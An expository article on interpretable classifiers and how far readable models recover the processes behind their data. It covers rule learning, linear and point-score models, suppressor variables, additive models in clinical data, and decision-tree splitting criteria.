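# Interpretable classifiers and the recovery of generative processes

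## Readable classifiers and the processes that generate data

A classifier is a function that takes features of a case, which are measured or computed properties, and returns a label, the name of one of several classes. An interpretable classifier is one whose whole computation a person can follow, such as a weighted sum of a few numbers, a tree of questions, a list of rules or a short program. People want such classifiers partly to check decisions about loans or medical treatment, and partly because a readable rule might teach them something about the world. The second use is more demanding because a rule can predict very well which patients have a disease and still misrepresent how the disease works.

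Suppose a clinic has records of 1,000 patients who came in with a respiratory complaint. The features are temperature, cough (yes or no), age and days since the first symptom. The label, "flu" or "not flu", comes from a laboratory test, and the clinic wants a rule that predicts it without the laboratory. The first step is to choose a hypothesis language, the set of models that the learning method can express. Here it contains every rule that joins at most two conditions with "and". The method tries these rules on 800 of the records and returns the one with the fewest mistakes: flu if the temperature is above 38 °C and the patient has a cough. That rule mislabels 96 of the 800, a training error of 12%. It mislabels 30 of the other 200, which were not used in the search, a held-out error of 15%. The held-out error is the better guide to new patients, because the rule was chosen for its fit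 to the 800. If the language allowed hundreds of conditions per rule, the method could single out each flu patient by exact age and temperature. The training error would then fall to almost nothing, but the rule would be of little use for new patients.

The hypothesis language also limits what anyone can discover. Michalski (1983), in *A theory and methodology of inductive learning*, described learning from examples as a heuristic search through a space of symbolic descriptions. The search cannot find a pattern outside that space, however much data it has. Bau (2024), in *A History of Interpretable Machine Learning*, concludes that no language suits every problem from the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that all learning methods perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems. Someone therefore has to decide which kinds of pattern the method will favour.

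### What "interpretable" means

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2018) found that researchers writing about interpretability had different aims and often called their models interpretable without explaining why. Lipton also distinguished three meanings of "transparent model".

Simulatability, the strictest form of transparency, requires that a person can use the inputs and the model's parameters to work through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. The clinic's rule easily meets this requirement. A decision tree with thousands of nodes meets it only partly, because each patient follows one short path but nobody can hold the whole tree in mind. A model's size therefore matters more than its type, and Lipton concludes that a deep tree or an unwieldy rule list could be less transparent than a compact neural network.

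A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and step has an intuitive meaning on its own, as when a node of a tree stands for "diastolic blood pressure over 150". A model with obscure features doesn't meet this condition. Even a model that does can mislead its readers. In Lipton's example, the weight that links vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the features include old age, infancy or immune deficiency, and it looks equally sensible either way.

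Algorithmic transparency concerns the learning method, not the model it returns. For linear models, one can prove that training converges to a unique solution, but deep learning offers no such guarantee in advance. The definition of an interpretable classifier given above is close to simulatability, and a classifier can meet it even if no one understands the method that found it.

An opaque classifier can instead come with an explanation added afterwards, which Lipton calls post hoc. The explanation might be a sentence written by a second model, a set of similar cases, or a saliency map, which marks the parts of an image that most affect the output. Saliency maps hold only locally, and moving a single pixel may produce a very different map. An early and more ambitious example is Trepan, which Craven (1996) presented in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*. Trepan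 queries a trained network and grows a decision tree that approximates the network's outputs. Craven measured the trees' accuracy and their fidelity, the share of cases in which the tree and network make the same prediction. Where networks predicted better than trees learned directly from the data, Trepan's trees did too, with about the same complexity as the directly learned trees.

A clinic that replaces the network with a Trepan tree has an interpretable classifier. If it instead keeps the network and shows patients the tree as an explanation, then wherever the two disagree, patients see reasons for a decision that the network did not make. This gap is central to the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's later case against explaining black boxes.

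### Discriminative and generative models

The generative process is the mechanism in the world that produced the features and labels. In the clinic, a virus infects a person, the infection raises their temperature and causes a cough, and a swab picks up the virus. The clinic's rule goes in the opposite direction, from symptoms to disease. It is a discriminative model, which gives the label *y* from the features *x* or, in probabilistic form, P(*y* | *x*). A generative model describes how features and labels arise together by giving P(*x*, *y*), commonly as P(*y*) · P(*x* | *y*), where P(*y*) is how common each class is and P(*x* | *y*) describes what its members look like.

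Anyone with a generative model can compute the corresponding discriminative model by Bayes' rule. Suppose 10% of patients have flu, and 90% of those with flu and 20% of the others have a fever. Then feverish flu patients make up 9% of all patients and other feverish patients 18%, so a patient with a fever has flu with probability 9/27, or one in three. For a patient without a fever, the probability is just over 1%. But the discriminative model is not enough to recover the generative one. In a clinic where 17% of patients have flu, and 96% of those and 40% of the rest have a fever, both probabilities are practically the same. Someone who knew only the discriminative model could not tell the two clinics apart, although their rates of flu and fever differ.

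*On the Understandability of Rule Learning* (Fürnkranz, 2017) credits Michalski with a related distinction between discriminative and characteristic rules. A discriminative rule tells one class from the others, and a few properties usually suffice, so the most interesting ones are minimal. A characteristic rule collects all the properties that are representative of the class. It comes closer to describing what members of the class look like, but it doesn't give probabilities or explain causes. Generative models can also be wrong about causes. For example, a model that treats fever and cough as independent among flu patients is generative in form whether or not the symptoms are actually independent.

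### Three degrees of recovery

A classifier can give the same labels as the process that generated its data, have the same structure, or use variables with the same meaning. A nurse might isolate every patient on a ward who has both a fever and a cough, while a program learns from video of the ward to predict whom the nurse will isolate.

A model recovers the labels when it gives each case the same label as the process does. The program could do this by detecting the warning sign that the nurse hangs on the door. Held-out error measures this degree of recovery, but only for cases from the same source as the training data. In Lipton's simpler example, basketballs are the only orange objects in a dataset, so a classifier that calls everything orange a basketball will score well on held-out images too.

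A model recovers the structure of a process when it has the same parts, connected in the same way. Here, the parts are two conditions joined by "and". If the signs are taken down, the program that relied on them fails, while one with the right structure still works. In general, telling the two apart requires a change in the world or assumptions about the process. Lipton describes a case in which a model of pneumonia deaths gave patients with asthma a lower risk, presumably because doctors had treated them more aggressively. The association was real in that hospital's records, but a hospital that read it as a fact about asthma and gave such patients less care would have removed the cause of the low risk.

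Recovering meaning is stricter still. Suppose the process is *label = F and C*, where F is fever and C is cough, and the program computes two intermediate variables, A and B, and returns *A and B*. Its developers have named A "fever" and B "cough", but A detects coughing and B detects fever. Since the order of the terms in "and" makes no difference, the structure and every label are still right. But a doctor who asks the program for a list of feverish patients will get the ones who cough. More data on whom the nurse isolated would never expose the mistake, because the meanings are not identifiable from the labels, meaning that even unlimited data of that kind fits more than one answer. To find the mistake, someone has to compare A with thermometer readings.

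### From expert systems to opaque models and back

The first widely used readable classifiers were hand-written. Expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s combined a knowledge base of if-then rules with an inference engine, a program that finds the rules whose conditions hold, selects one and carries out its action. When a user queried the advice, the system displayed the rules that had led to it. Knowledge engineers obtained the rules by interviewing specialists, a slow process that the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum called the bottleneck problem of applied artificial intelligence. Michie (1985), in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, estimated that after nearly ten years no more than ten systems were earning money. Tests at Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh suggested that there were so few because experts soon lost the ability to put their own rules into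 words as a skill grew more complex. Yet the same experts trained apprentices successfully, mostly by showing them well-chosen examples. Michie proposed teaching machines the same way, with a program inducing the rules from examples.

The standard evidence that this could work is Michalski and Chilausky's *Knowledge Acquisition by Encoding Expert Rules versus Computer Induction from Examples* (1980, reprinted 1999), which compared expert-written rules for diagnosing soybean diseases with rules induced from examples and found that the induced rules did better. In Michie's account, the program learned from 307 diseased plants, each described by 35 features and labeled with a confirmed diagnosis of one of 19 diseases. On 376 new cases, rules from the plant pathologist Barry Jacobsen were right 83% of the time, while the induced rules misdiagnosed one plant. Jacobsen improved his rules to 93%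 accuracy, then adopted the machine's rules as reference material.

The size of the gap depends on how one scores it. Michalski, Davis and colleagues (1983), in *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois*, tested a later version, with 17 diseases, on 340 cases. Its first choice was right in 71.8% of cases with the expert rules and 97.6% with the induced ones. The system could also offer alternative diagnoses, and counting those raises the figures to 96.9% and 100%. The expert rules therefore usually included the right diagnosis but often failed to rank it first.

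A farmer could have read both sets of rules and worked through them on paper. The expert rule for powdery mildew gives 80% of its weight to three significant signs (August or September, abnormal leaves, mildew on the upper leaf surface) and 20% to two confirmatory ones (low rainfall, temperature at least normal). A plant with all three significant signs and one of the two others scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, above the 0.65 threshold for offering a diagnosis. The induced rules differ in character. The one for purple seed stain has two branches, and the shorter branch requires only normal leaves, abnormal seeds and normal seed size, with no mention of purple. It is a discriminative rule in Michalski's sense, since it is enough to tell this disease from the others in the study but describes the disease poorly.

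A later attempt to reuse the data shows that high accuracy is little evidence that such rules describe a disease correctly. In correspondence that Bloedorn (1992) forwarded in *Soybean data explanation*, the researcher Marion Edwards compared the public copy of the soybean data with another set of cases from Michalski's group. For one leaf disease, the expert rule required normal or higher rainfall, while the induced rule required normal or lower. The ten cases in the public copy had low or normal rainfall, and the 17 from Michalski's group had normal or high. Edwards could not establish which was correct. The expert rule identified half the cases in either version of the data, as long as its rainfall condition matched that version, so its score could not show whether wet or dry weather favours the disease.

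Edwards also found 144 plants with normal stems that the public file listed as having fallen over, and concluded that somebody had probably reversed the codes for yes and no. Correcting this and the other contradictions raised the expert rules' average identification rate only from 82.9% to 83.0%, but false alarms for brown stem rot fell by 73, because only that disease's rule used the feature.

In *Natural Induction and Conceptual Clustering*, Michalski, Kaufman and colleagues (2006) later placed equal emphasis on predictive accuracy and on how well people could understand the result, and called their method a "transparent box". Their program AQ21 first scores candidate rules for quality, which combines how many positive examples a rule covers with how reliably it excludes negative ones. It discards any rule whose quality falls more than a set percentage below the best, then picks the simplest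 of the rest, measuring complexity by adding a fixed amount for each "and", "or" and comparison. From the gene activity of 46 children with a brain tumour, it produced two rules that used four genes out of 2,059 to recognise tumours that had spread. A biologist can read those rules in a minute, but AQ21's criteria of quality and simplicity don't test whether the four genes play any part in the spread.

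In 1988 Michie turned the demand for readability into a scale, which Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018) set out in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*. A learner meets the weak criterion if its predictions improve with more data. The strong criterion also requires it to give its hypotheses in symbolic form. The ultra-strong criterion further requires it to teach the hypothesis to a human, who must then perform better than a human who studied only the training data. Jacobsen's adoption of the soybean rules suggests they might meet this criterion, but nobody measured whether Jacobsen diagnosed better afterwards, and Muggleton and colleagues ran the first documented test of the criterion. Michie's scale concerns the learner and its human reader rather than the three degrees of recovery, so a rule could pass the ultra-strong test by teaching people to predict labels from the sign on the door.

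The field then moved away from readability. Accuracy was easier to measure than comprehensibility, and Muggleton and colleagues note that definitions of machine learning in the 1990s tended to include only accuracy, which favoured statistical methods over symbolic ones. Bau writes that by the end of that decade, the growth of data had made clear that the early interpretable methods did not scale as well as some opaque ones. In 2012 AlexNet, a deep neural network, won an image classification contest by a wide margin, and many practitioners accepted models whose internal variables nobody had designed to be readable.

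Interest in readable models returned during the 2010s, partly because of concern about safety. In 2013, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, summarised what it took to be a common view in *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*: testing a black box gives some confidence in it, but a system open to inspection allows further checks, including in some cases mathematical proof that it meets a specification. Many of the most useful methods, however, were among the least transparent. MIRI suggested investing disproportionately in transparent methods and in techniques for making opaque ones more transparent, though it doubted its own division of methods into these categories. Two hundred logical rules may be clearer than a network of 200 probabilistic variables, but with 100,000 of each, a person can at least query the network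 about a given variable and may have no similar way to examine the rules. The Future of Life Institute's *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* (2017) listed the transparency of "whiteboxes" and the interpretability of "blackboxes" as separate topics.

Safety is a reason to want models that people can check, but it doesn't settle whether readable models are also better at revealing how the world works. Lipton thought linear models had the better record in studying the natural world, but saw no theoretical reason why this must be so.

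## Linear models, point scores and additive models

A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and predicts one class if the total is above zero and the other if it is below. With only a few features, a person can do the calculation on paper. In 1936, the statistician Ronald Fisher published an early method for choosing the weights, which he used to tell iris species apart from four measurements of their flowers. His method chooses the weights that put the average totals of two groups as far apart as possible, relative to the spread of totals within each group.

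### From a generative process to a weighted sum

Fisher's criterion doesn't describe how the measurements arise, but the same weights follow from a simple generative process. Suppose the features in each class have a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. The classes have different means, μ₁ and μ₀, but share a covariance matrix Σ, which holds the variance of each feature and the covariance of each pair. Bayes' rule then gives the log-odds of class 1, the logarithm of P(1 | *x*) / P(0 | *x*), as

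log(π₁/π₀) − ½(*x* − μ₁)ᵀΣ⁻¹(*x* − μ₁) + ½(*x* − μ₀)ᵀΣ⁻¹(*x* − μ₀),

where π₁ and π₀ are the proportions of cases in the two classes. Multiplying out the brackets produces the term *x*ᵀΣ⁻¹*x* twice with opposite signs, so it cancels. The rest has the form *w*ᵀ*x* + *b*, where *b* is a constant and

*w* = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀).

On data from this process, no classifier has a lower error rate than this weighted sum. If the classes had different covariance matrices, the squared terms would remain and the boundary between the classes would generally be curved.

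A linear classifier can therefore follow exactly from a generative process, but like other discriminative models it doesn't identify that process. Suppose that half the patients in each of two clinics have flu, and that the only feature is temperature, which is Gaussian within each group. In the first clinic, patients average 39 °C with flu and 37 °C without, with a variance of 1 in each group, so the weight on temperature is 2/1 = 2 and the boundary is at 38 °C. In the second, the averages are 38.5 °C and 37.5 °C and the variance is 0.5, so the weight is 1/0.5 = 2 and the boundary is again 38 °C. Both classifiers give any patient the same probability of flu, although the difference between the groups is twice as large in the first clinic. The log-odds are also a weighted sum when the features are yes-or-no symptoms that are independent within each class, so a linear classifier doesn't imply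 Gaussian features either.

Logistic regression makes no assumption about how the features arise and fits the weights directly. It sets P(*y* = 1 | *x*) = 1/(1 + e^−(*w*ᵀ*x* + *b*)) and, with labels coded as 1 and −1, chooses the weights that minimise the logistic loss, the sum of log(1 + e^−*y*(*w*ᵀ*x* + *b*)) over the training cases. A case adds almost nothing to the loss if the model assigns its correct label a probability near 1, and a lot if that probability is near 0. If a feature has a weight of 0.7, increasing it by one unit with the others unchanged multiplies the odds that *y* = 1 by e^0.7, or about two.

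A linear model with hundreds of features is hard to read. The lasso, which Robert Tibshirani introduced in 1996, adds a penalty to the loss equal to λ times the sum of the absolute weights. A feature's weight stays at exactly zero if a small weight would reduce the loss by less than it would add to the penalty. The penalty also shrinks the remaining weights. The lasso may keep one of several correlated features and drop the rest, so a feature with zero weight may still play a part in the generative process.

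### Point scores

People used still simpler linear models long before they had computers to fit them. *FasterRisk* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) traces the practice at least to the sociologist Ernest Burgess, whose parole score gave prisoners between 0 and 21 points for their criminal history and background. Doctors use a similar score, CHADS₂, to estimate the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat). It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, being 75 or older, and diabetes, and two for an earlier stroke. *Buffered AUC maximization for scoring systems via mixed-integer optimization* (2026) reproduces the score's risk table, in which the risk rises from 1.9% for no points to 18.2% for six.

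Panels of experts wrote many point scores without data, and statisticians made others by rounding the weights of a logistic regression. In 1979 the psychologist Robyn Dawes showed that "improper" linear models, whose weights are not the ones that best fit the outcome (they might all be equal, for example), often predicted better than experts' own judgement. When higher values of every feature predict the outcome and the features tend to rise together, sums with quite different positive weights rank people in nearly the same order. A score's success at prediction is therefore weak evidence that its weights match anything in the world.

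Careless rounding can still distort a model. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a lasso model has the weights 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15, which round to 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Rounding makes the first three features equally important and discards the others, after the lasso has already shrunk all the weights. In *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Predictive Scoring Systems*, Ustun, Tracà and Rudin (2013) also objected that the lasso was designed mainly for accuracy and doesn't produce integers. Their alternative, SLIM, searches among integer weights from the start. The version in *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Optimized Medical Scoring Systems* (Ustun and Rudin, 2015) minimises the number of training errors plus a penalty for each feature used. The weights must have no common factor, so a score uses 1 and 2 rather than 2 and 4. Ustun and Rudin worked with a hospital's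 sleep laboratory to build a SLIM screening score for sleep apnea.

SLIM returns a yes or a no. RiskSLIM, the method from *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (2016), minimises the logistic loss instead, so each total corresponds to a probability. Its applications include a questionnaire for adult ADHD and a score for the risk of seizures in intensive care. Finding the best score is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. RiskSLIM repeatedly divides the space of possible scores and rules out parts of it, but the number of parts left to examine can grow exponentially with the number of features.

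FasterRisk finds a very good score, though not necessarily the best, in minutes on a laptop. It first ignores the integer requirement and builds a model one feature at a time, keeping the ten best candidates at each size. Next it swaps features to collect other models whose loss is nearly as low. Finally it multiplies each model's weights by a range of constants and rounds the results one at a time, checking the loss each time. Multiplying first allows finer distinctions between weights. For example, 1.45 and 0.87 both round to 1, but multiplied by three they become 4.35 and 2.61, which round to 4 and 3. The table that converts points into risk then divides the points by the same constant.

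The user receives a collection of scores. Liu and colleagues print two for estimating whether a breast lesion is malignant, both learned from the same records of biopsy patients:

| Feature | First card | Second card |
|---|---|---|
| Oval shape | −2 | not used |
| Irregular shape | 4 | 4 |
| Circumscribed (well-defined) margin | −5 | −5 |
| Spiculated (spiky) margin | 2 | 2 |
| Age 45 or over | not used | 1 |
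| Age 60 or over | 3 | 3 |

On held-out patients, the first card has an AUC of 0.853 and the second 0.859. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen malignant case scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. The two cards can still give the same patient different risks. A 65-year-old with an oval, well-defined lesion gets −2 − 5 + 3 = −4 points on the first card, a 13.8% risk, and −5 + 1 + 3 = −1 on the second, a 21.9% risk. A doctor can check either sum in seconds, but neither card shows whether an oval shape has anything to do with the disease.

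Recent work has changed what the search optimises. *Buffered AUC maximization for scoring systems via mixed-integer optimization* chooses points by how well the totals rank cases. *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (2026) uses net benefit, which counts correctly treated patients and subtracts a penalty for each false alarm. The penalty depends on the risk at which a doctor would treat. If that risk is 10%, nine false alarms cancel one correct treatment. *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (2026) uses language models to build scores, and cautions that integer weights alone don't make a score fit for use in a clinic.

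### Suppressor variables

Weights that predict the label perfectly can still mislead a reader about the process that generated the data. For example, one sensor might record *x*₁ = *z* + η, where *z* is the label, either −1 or 1, and η is electrical noise. A second sensor records only the noise, so *x*₂ = η. The weights (1, −1) recover the label exactly, because *x*₁ − *x*₂ = *z*. The second sensor's reading is independent of *z*, so it can't predict the label on its own, but a reader could easily conclude from the equal-sized weights that both sensors detect the signal. A feature like *x*₂, which is unrelated to the label but improves prediction by removing noise from another feature, is called a suppressor variable.

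In their 2014 work on interpreting brain recordings, the neuroscientist Stefan Haufe and colleagues recommended multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix of the features. If *z* and η are independent and each has a variance of 1, then *x*₁ has a variance of 2, *x*₂ has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 1. The first entry of the product is 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 1, and the second is 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0. The result, (1, 0), is the activation pattern, and each of its entries is the covariance between one feature and the model's output. Unlike the weights, which extract *z* from the sensors, the pattern describes how *z* appears in them, so it is a small part of a generative model.

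This works because Fisher's formula is *w* = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), where Σ is the covariance within each class. Multiplying *w* by Σ therefore gives μ₁ − μ₀, the difference between the class means. A suppressor has the same mean in both classes, so its entry in this difference is zero. Using the covariance of the whole dataset instead of Σ changes only the overall scale.

A suppressor can have a larger weight than the feature whose noise it removes. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) analysed two sensors whose noise has correlation *c* and standard deviations *s*₁ and *s*₂. Only the first sensor responds to the label, and the best weights are proportional to (1, −*c s*₁/*s*₂). With *c* = 0.8, *s*₁ = 2 and *s*₂ = 0.5, the uninformative sensor's weight is −3.2 times that of the first. They also showed that many popular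 measures of feature importance rate suppressors as important. One such measure is how much the predictions worsen when a feature's values are shuffled among the cases. Shuffling the second sensor's values stops the noise from cancelling, so that sensor appears important.

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) gives a medical version. A disease is equally common in men and women, but its blood marker has a different normal level in each sex. A good model subtracts that level, so it gives sex a weight, and a clinician may wrongly infer from that weight that sex affects the risk of the disease. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) raises the same problem for hiring. A model that gives weight to an applicant's sex may be using it to predict performance or to remove its influence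 from another feature.

A reader can't tell from the weights alone which of these is happening. Suppose both sensors respond to the label, with *x*₁ = *z* + ε₁ and *x*₂ = −*z* + ε₂, where the noise terms are independent and of equal size. The best weights are again proportional to (1, −1), but now the pattern is too. The same classifier therefore fits both a process in which the second sensor is pure noise and one in which it is as informative as the first. A reader needs the covariance of the features to distinguish the two, and that comes from the data, not the classifier. Haufe and colleagues conclude that no model is simple enough to interpret without knowledge of the data's distribution or the process behind it. This applies to sparse models too, because the best sparse model may need a suppressor.

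The pattern shows which features vary with the output, but not whether a feature is a cause of the label, an effect of it or neither. It also requires a linear model. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends it to non-linear models with PatternLocal, which fits a linear approximation to the model around one case and computes the pattern from nearby data. In the paper's test problem, *x*₁ = *s*₁ + *d*, *x*₂ = *s*₂ − *d* and *x*₃ = *d*, and the label is the sign of *s*₁*s*₂. Three standard explanation methods gave *x*₃ substantial importance, while PatternLocal gave it almost none.

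Haufe and colleagues propose that a method should mark a feature as important only if the feature is statistically associated with the label. In the same problem, this criterion would reject *x*₁ and *x*₂, which carry the signal, along with the suppressor. Each of these two features is independent of the label when taken alone, because *s*₁ and *s*₂ matter only in combination.

### Additive models

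A linear model can't represent a danger that is high at both very low and very high heart rates. A generalized additive model (GAM) can, because it replaces each weighted feature with a curve:

g(E[*y*]) = β₀ + f₁(*x*₁) + f₂(*x*₂) + … + f_p(*x*_p).

For a yes-or-no label, E[*y*] is the probability of a yes, and g turns it into log-odds. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. A point score with several cut-offs for one feature is also additive, and its curves are step functions. On the second breast lesion card, for example, the curve for age rises by one point at 45 and by three more at 60. To read a GAM, a person finds the height of each curve at the patient's value for that feature and adds the heights.

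Explainable boosting machines are GAMs that learn their curves from many small decision trees. All the curves start flat. For each feature in turn, the algorithm trains a small tree on that feature alone to predict the remaining errors, then adds a fraction of the tree's output to the feature's curve. It cycles through the features many times, and repeats the whole procedure on random resamples of the data. The final curves are averages over the resamples, and the variation between resamples gives error bars. Trees can produce sudden jumps, which smooth curves would hide. Some versions also include terms for pairs of features, which a reader can view as heat maps.

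Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, applied such a model to the pneumonia data in which asthma appeared to lower the risk of death. The problem dated from a mid-1990s project to predict which patients could safely recover at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, but a rule learner trained on the same kind of data learned that asthma means lower risk. It learned this because hospitals had usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, the more aggressive treatment that Lipton mentions. The researchers could have repaired the networks for asthma, but they rejected them because they couldn't tell whether the networks had learned other errors, such as a similar one about pregnant women. They chose logistic regression instead, where they could change the asthma weight by hand.

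The later study used records of 14,199 patients with 46 features each, and its additive model was at least as accurate as the opaque methods it was compared with. Its curves showed the asthma effect again, along with lower risks for people with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The team suspected that these patients also get care earlier and more aggressively. In a 2017 talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana said the original neural network had probably learned the patterns for chest pain and heart disease too. Nobody had noticed because the rule learner hadn't returned rules about them, so inspecting that one readable model had uncovered only some of the misleading patterns in the data.

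Each curve averages zero over the training patients, so an expert can delete the asthma curve without shifting the average prediction, or redraw it to raise the risk. Either edit makes the model safer, but neither recovers the danger of untreated asthma. The records contain few, if any, patients who would show that danger, so whoever redraws the curve must supply the estimate. Deleting the curve may also leave part of its effect in the model, since wheezing and chronic lung disease are also features and could carry it.

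Other curves reflected how staff had recorded the data. The curve for heart rate was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute, and the team found no patients in that range. Staff had entered zero for the 91% of patients whose heart rate was normal or unmeasured. A missing blood urea test was associated with lower risk, presumably because doctors seldom ordered it for patients who looked healthy.

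Reading curves becomes harder as models grow. The team's second model, which predicted whether patients would return to hospital within 30 days, had more than 4,000 terms. The researchers ranked terms by their contribution to individual patients' risk rather than trying to examine the whole model. One patient's predicted probability of 93% came largely from 40 past inpatient visits, 19 of them in the previous year.

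A decade later, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025), in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, used such distortions as evidence about treatment. In their simulations, a patient's untreated risk rises smoothly with a blood marker, and doctors treat above a threshold. The observed risk drops suddenly at the threshold if doctors follow it strictly, but rises and then falls if they follow it loosely. They built statistical tests for both shapes and applied them to the curves of boosted additive models trained on three datasets of intensive care records, collected at one hospital over three decades. In all three, the risk of death fell once blood sodium passed 150 mEq/L, a dangerously high level, and patients above 155 had a lower risk than those at 145. Treatment records in the latest dataset showed more water and electrolyte replacement at these high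 levels.

Here a readable model helped recover part of a generative process, though that part was medical practice and not the biology of sodium. This inference also required an assumption from outside the model, that risk without treatment would change smoothly. On its own, a dip in the fitted curve is equally compatible with high sodium being good for patients.

The curves in an additive model may not be unique. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025) describe several kinds of non-identifiability in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, and urge restraint in calling these models interpretable or suitable for safety-critical uses. In the simplest kind, adding a constant to one curve and subtracting it from another changes no prediction, which is why Caruana's team fixed each curve's average at zero. That convention doesn't help when two features always rise and fall together. Any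 bump can then move from one curve to the other without changing the predictions, so the data can't show which feature it belongs to.

Additive models also have the suppressor problem, since a curve can be far from flat only because the model uses it to cancel noise in another feature. *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2025) adapts the activation pattern to address this. The resulting method, PatternGAM, measures how each curve's values vary with the model's total output. Slides by Clark and colleagues (2026) report three kinds of mismatch in a model of hospital deaths. Some features predicted death on their own but the model did not use them, some carried no information but had sizeable curves, and some shifted the prediction in the opposite direction to their own association with death. The correction would not remove the asthma effect, because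 asthma is statistically associated with survival in the pneumonia records.

### How people use small linear models

Caruana's team had the training and time to question each curve. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested what ordinary users do with a readable model in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments using a linear model's predictions. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, but the model used either two features or eight, and its weights were either shown or hidden. The two-feature version added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

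In the first experiment, 1,250 people took part, about a fifth of them without a model. The others guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price. People who saw the weights of the two-feature model guessed its predictions best. They also reported more confidence in their model than people with the eight-feature black box did, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they didn't follow it any more closely. All versions of the model improved people's estimates, though on average participants would have done better still by copying its predictions.

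The researchers also included a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, which the model greatly overvalued. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. The result held in a second experiment with 750 people and prices scaled down to typical American levels. In both experiments, people who saw all eight weights were the worst at guessing the model's predictions and made the least accurate estimates.

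The difference disappeared in a third experiment, in which 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw the model. It returned in a fourth experiment with 800 people, but a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms essentially removed it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the displayed weights had distracted people from the apartment itself. If so, the remedy is to point out unusual cases or to ask people for their own judgement first.

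The participants were laypeople using one model that predicted prices, so the results may not carry over to doctors using a classifier. Some of the weights may also have confused them. The eight-feature model lowered its predicted price for each additional room, because the number of rooms overlaps with the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms, and a buyer could reasonably take that for an error. The weights did help the researchers, who designed the three-bathroom apartment by noticing how much the model added for a bathroom and working out when that would make the prediction wrong.

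## Decision trees and rule lists

Linear and additive models give each feature its own contribution, so the effect of one feature can't depend on another unless someone adds a term for the pair. Decision trees and rule lists are built from combinations of features. The 1984 book that introduced CART, a standard tree-learning method, opens with a tree for patients who have just had a heart attack. The tree predicts high risk if a patient's lowest systolic blood pressure in the first 24 hours was 91 or less. Otherwise, it predicts low risk for patients under 62.5 years old, and high risk for older patients who have sinus tachycardia, a fast heartbeat. A doctor reads the tree by following one path from the first test, the root, to a leaf, which holds the prediction.

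The approach predates CART, going back at least to 1963, when James Morgan and John Sonquist of the University of Michigan proposed Automatic Interaction Detection (AID) for survey data, where the effect of education on income, for example, may depend on age. AID repeatedly divided respondents into two groups so that members differed as little as possible from their group's average. Critics found that it readily split groups on noise. *Decision trees* (2023), a review of four decades of research, dates the method's prominence to around the 1980s, when statisticians developed CART and computer scientists developed ID3 roughly in parallel. Ross Quinlan wrote ID3 after Michie challenged him to learn rules for recognising lost positions in a chess endgame, and followed it with C4.5 in 1993.

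### Growing and pruning a tree

All these programs grow trees in the same way. The learner starts with every training case at the root. For each possible test, it divides the cases by the result and measures how mixed the labels are in the resulting groups. For a numerical feature such as temperature, the possible tests are thresholds between neighbouring values in the data. The learner keeps the test that leaves the groups least mixed, then repeats the procedure inside each group. It stops dividing a group when all its cases have the same label, when it has too few cases, or when no test would make the labels less mixed. The procedure is greedy, because it takes the best immediate split and never revises it.

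ID3 and C4.5 measure mixture by entropy. If *p*ₖ is the share of class *k* in a group *S*, then

H(*S*) = −Σₖ *p*ₖ log₂ *p*ₖ.

With two classes, entropy is one bit when they are equally common and zero when only one is present. The information gain of a test is the entropy before the split minus the average entropy after it, weighted by group size:

Gain = H(*S*) − Σᵥ (|*S*ᵥ| / |*S*|) · H(*S*ᵥ),

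where *S*ᵥ is the group of cases with answer *v*. CART normally uses Gini impurity instead, which is 1 − Σₖ *p*ₖ². This is the probability that two cases drawn at random from the group, with replacement, have different labels.

Suppose a clinic has 100 patients, 50 of whom have flu. Flu is present in 40 of the 50 patients with a fever and 10 of the 50 without. Splitting on fever reduces entropy from 1 bit to 0.72 bits in each group, an information gain of 0.28 bits, and reduces Gini impurity from 0.5 to 0.32. Splitting on cough gains only 0.04 bits, since flu is present in 36 of the 60 patients who cough and 14 of the 40 who don't. The learner therefore splits on fever.

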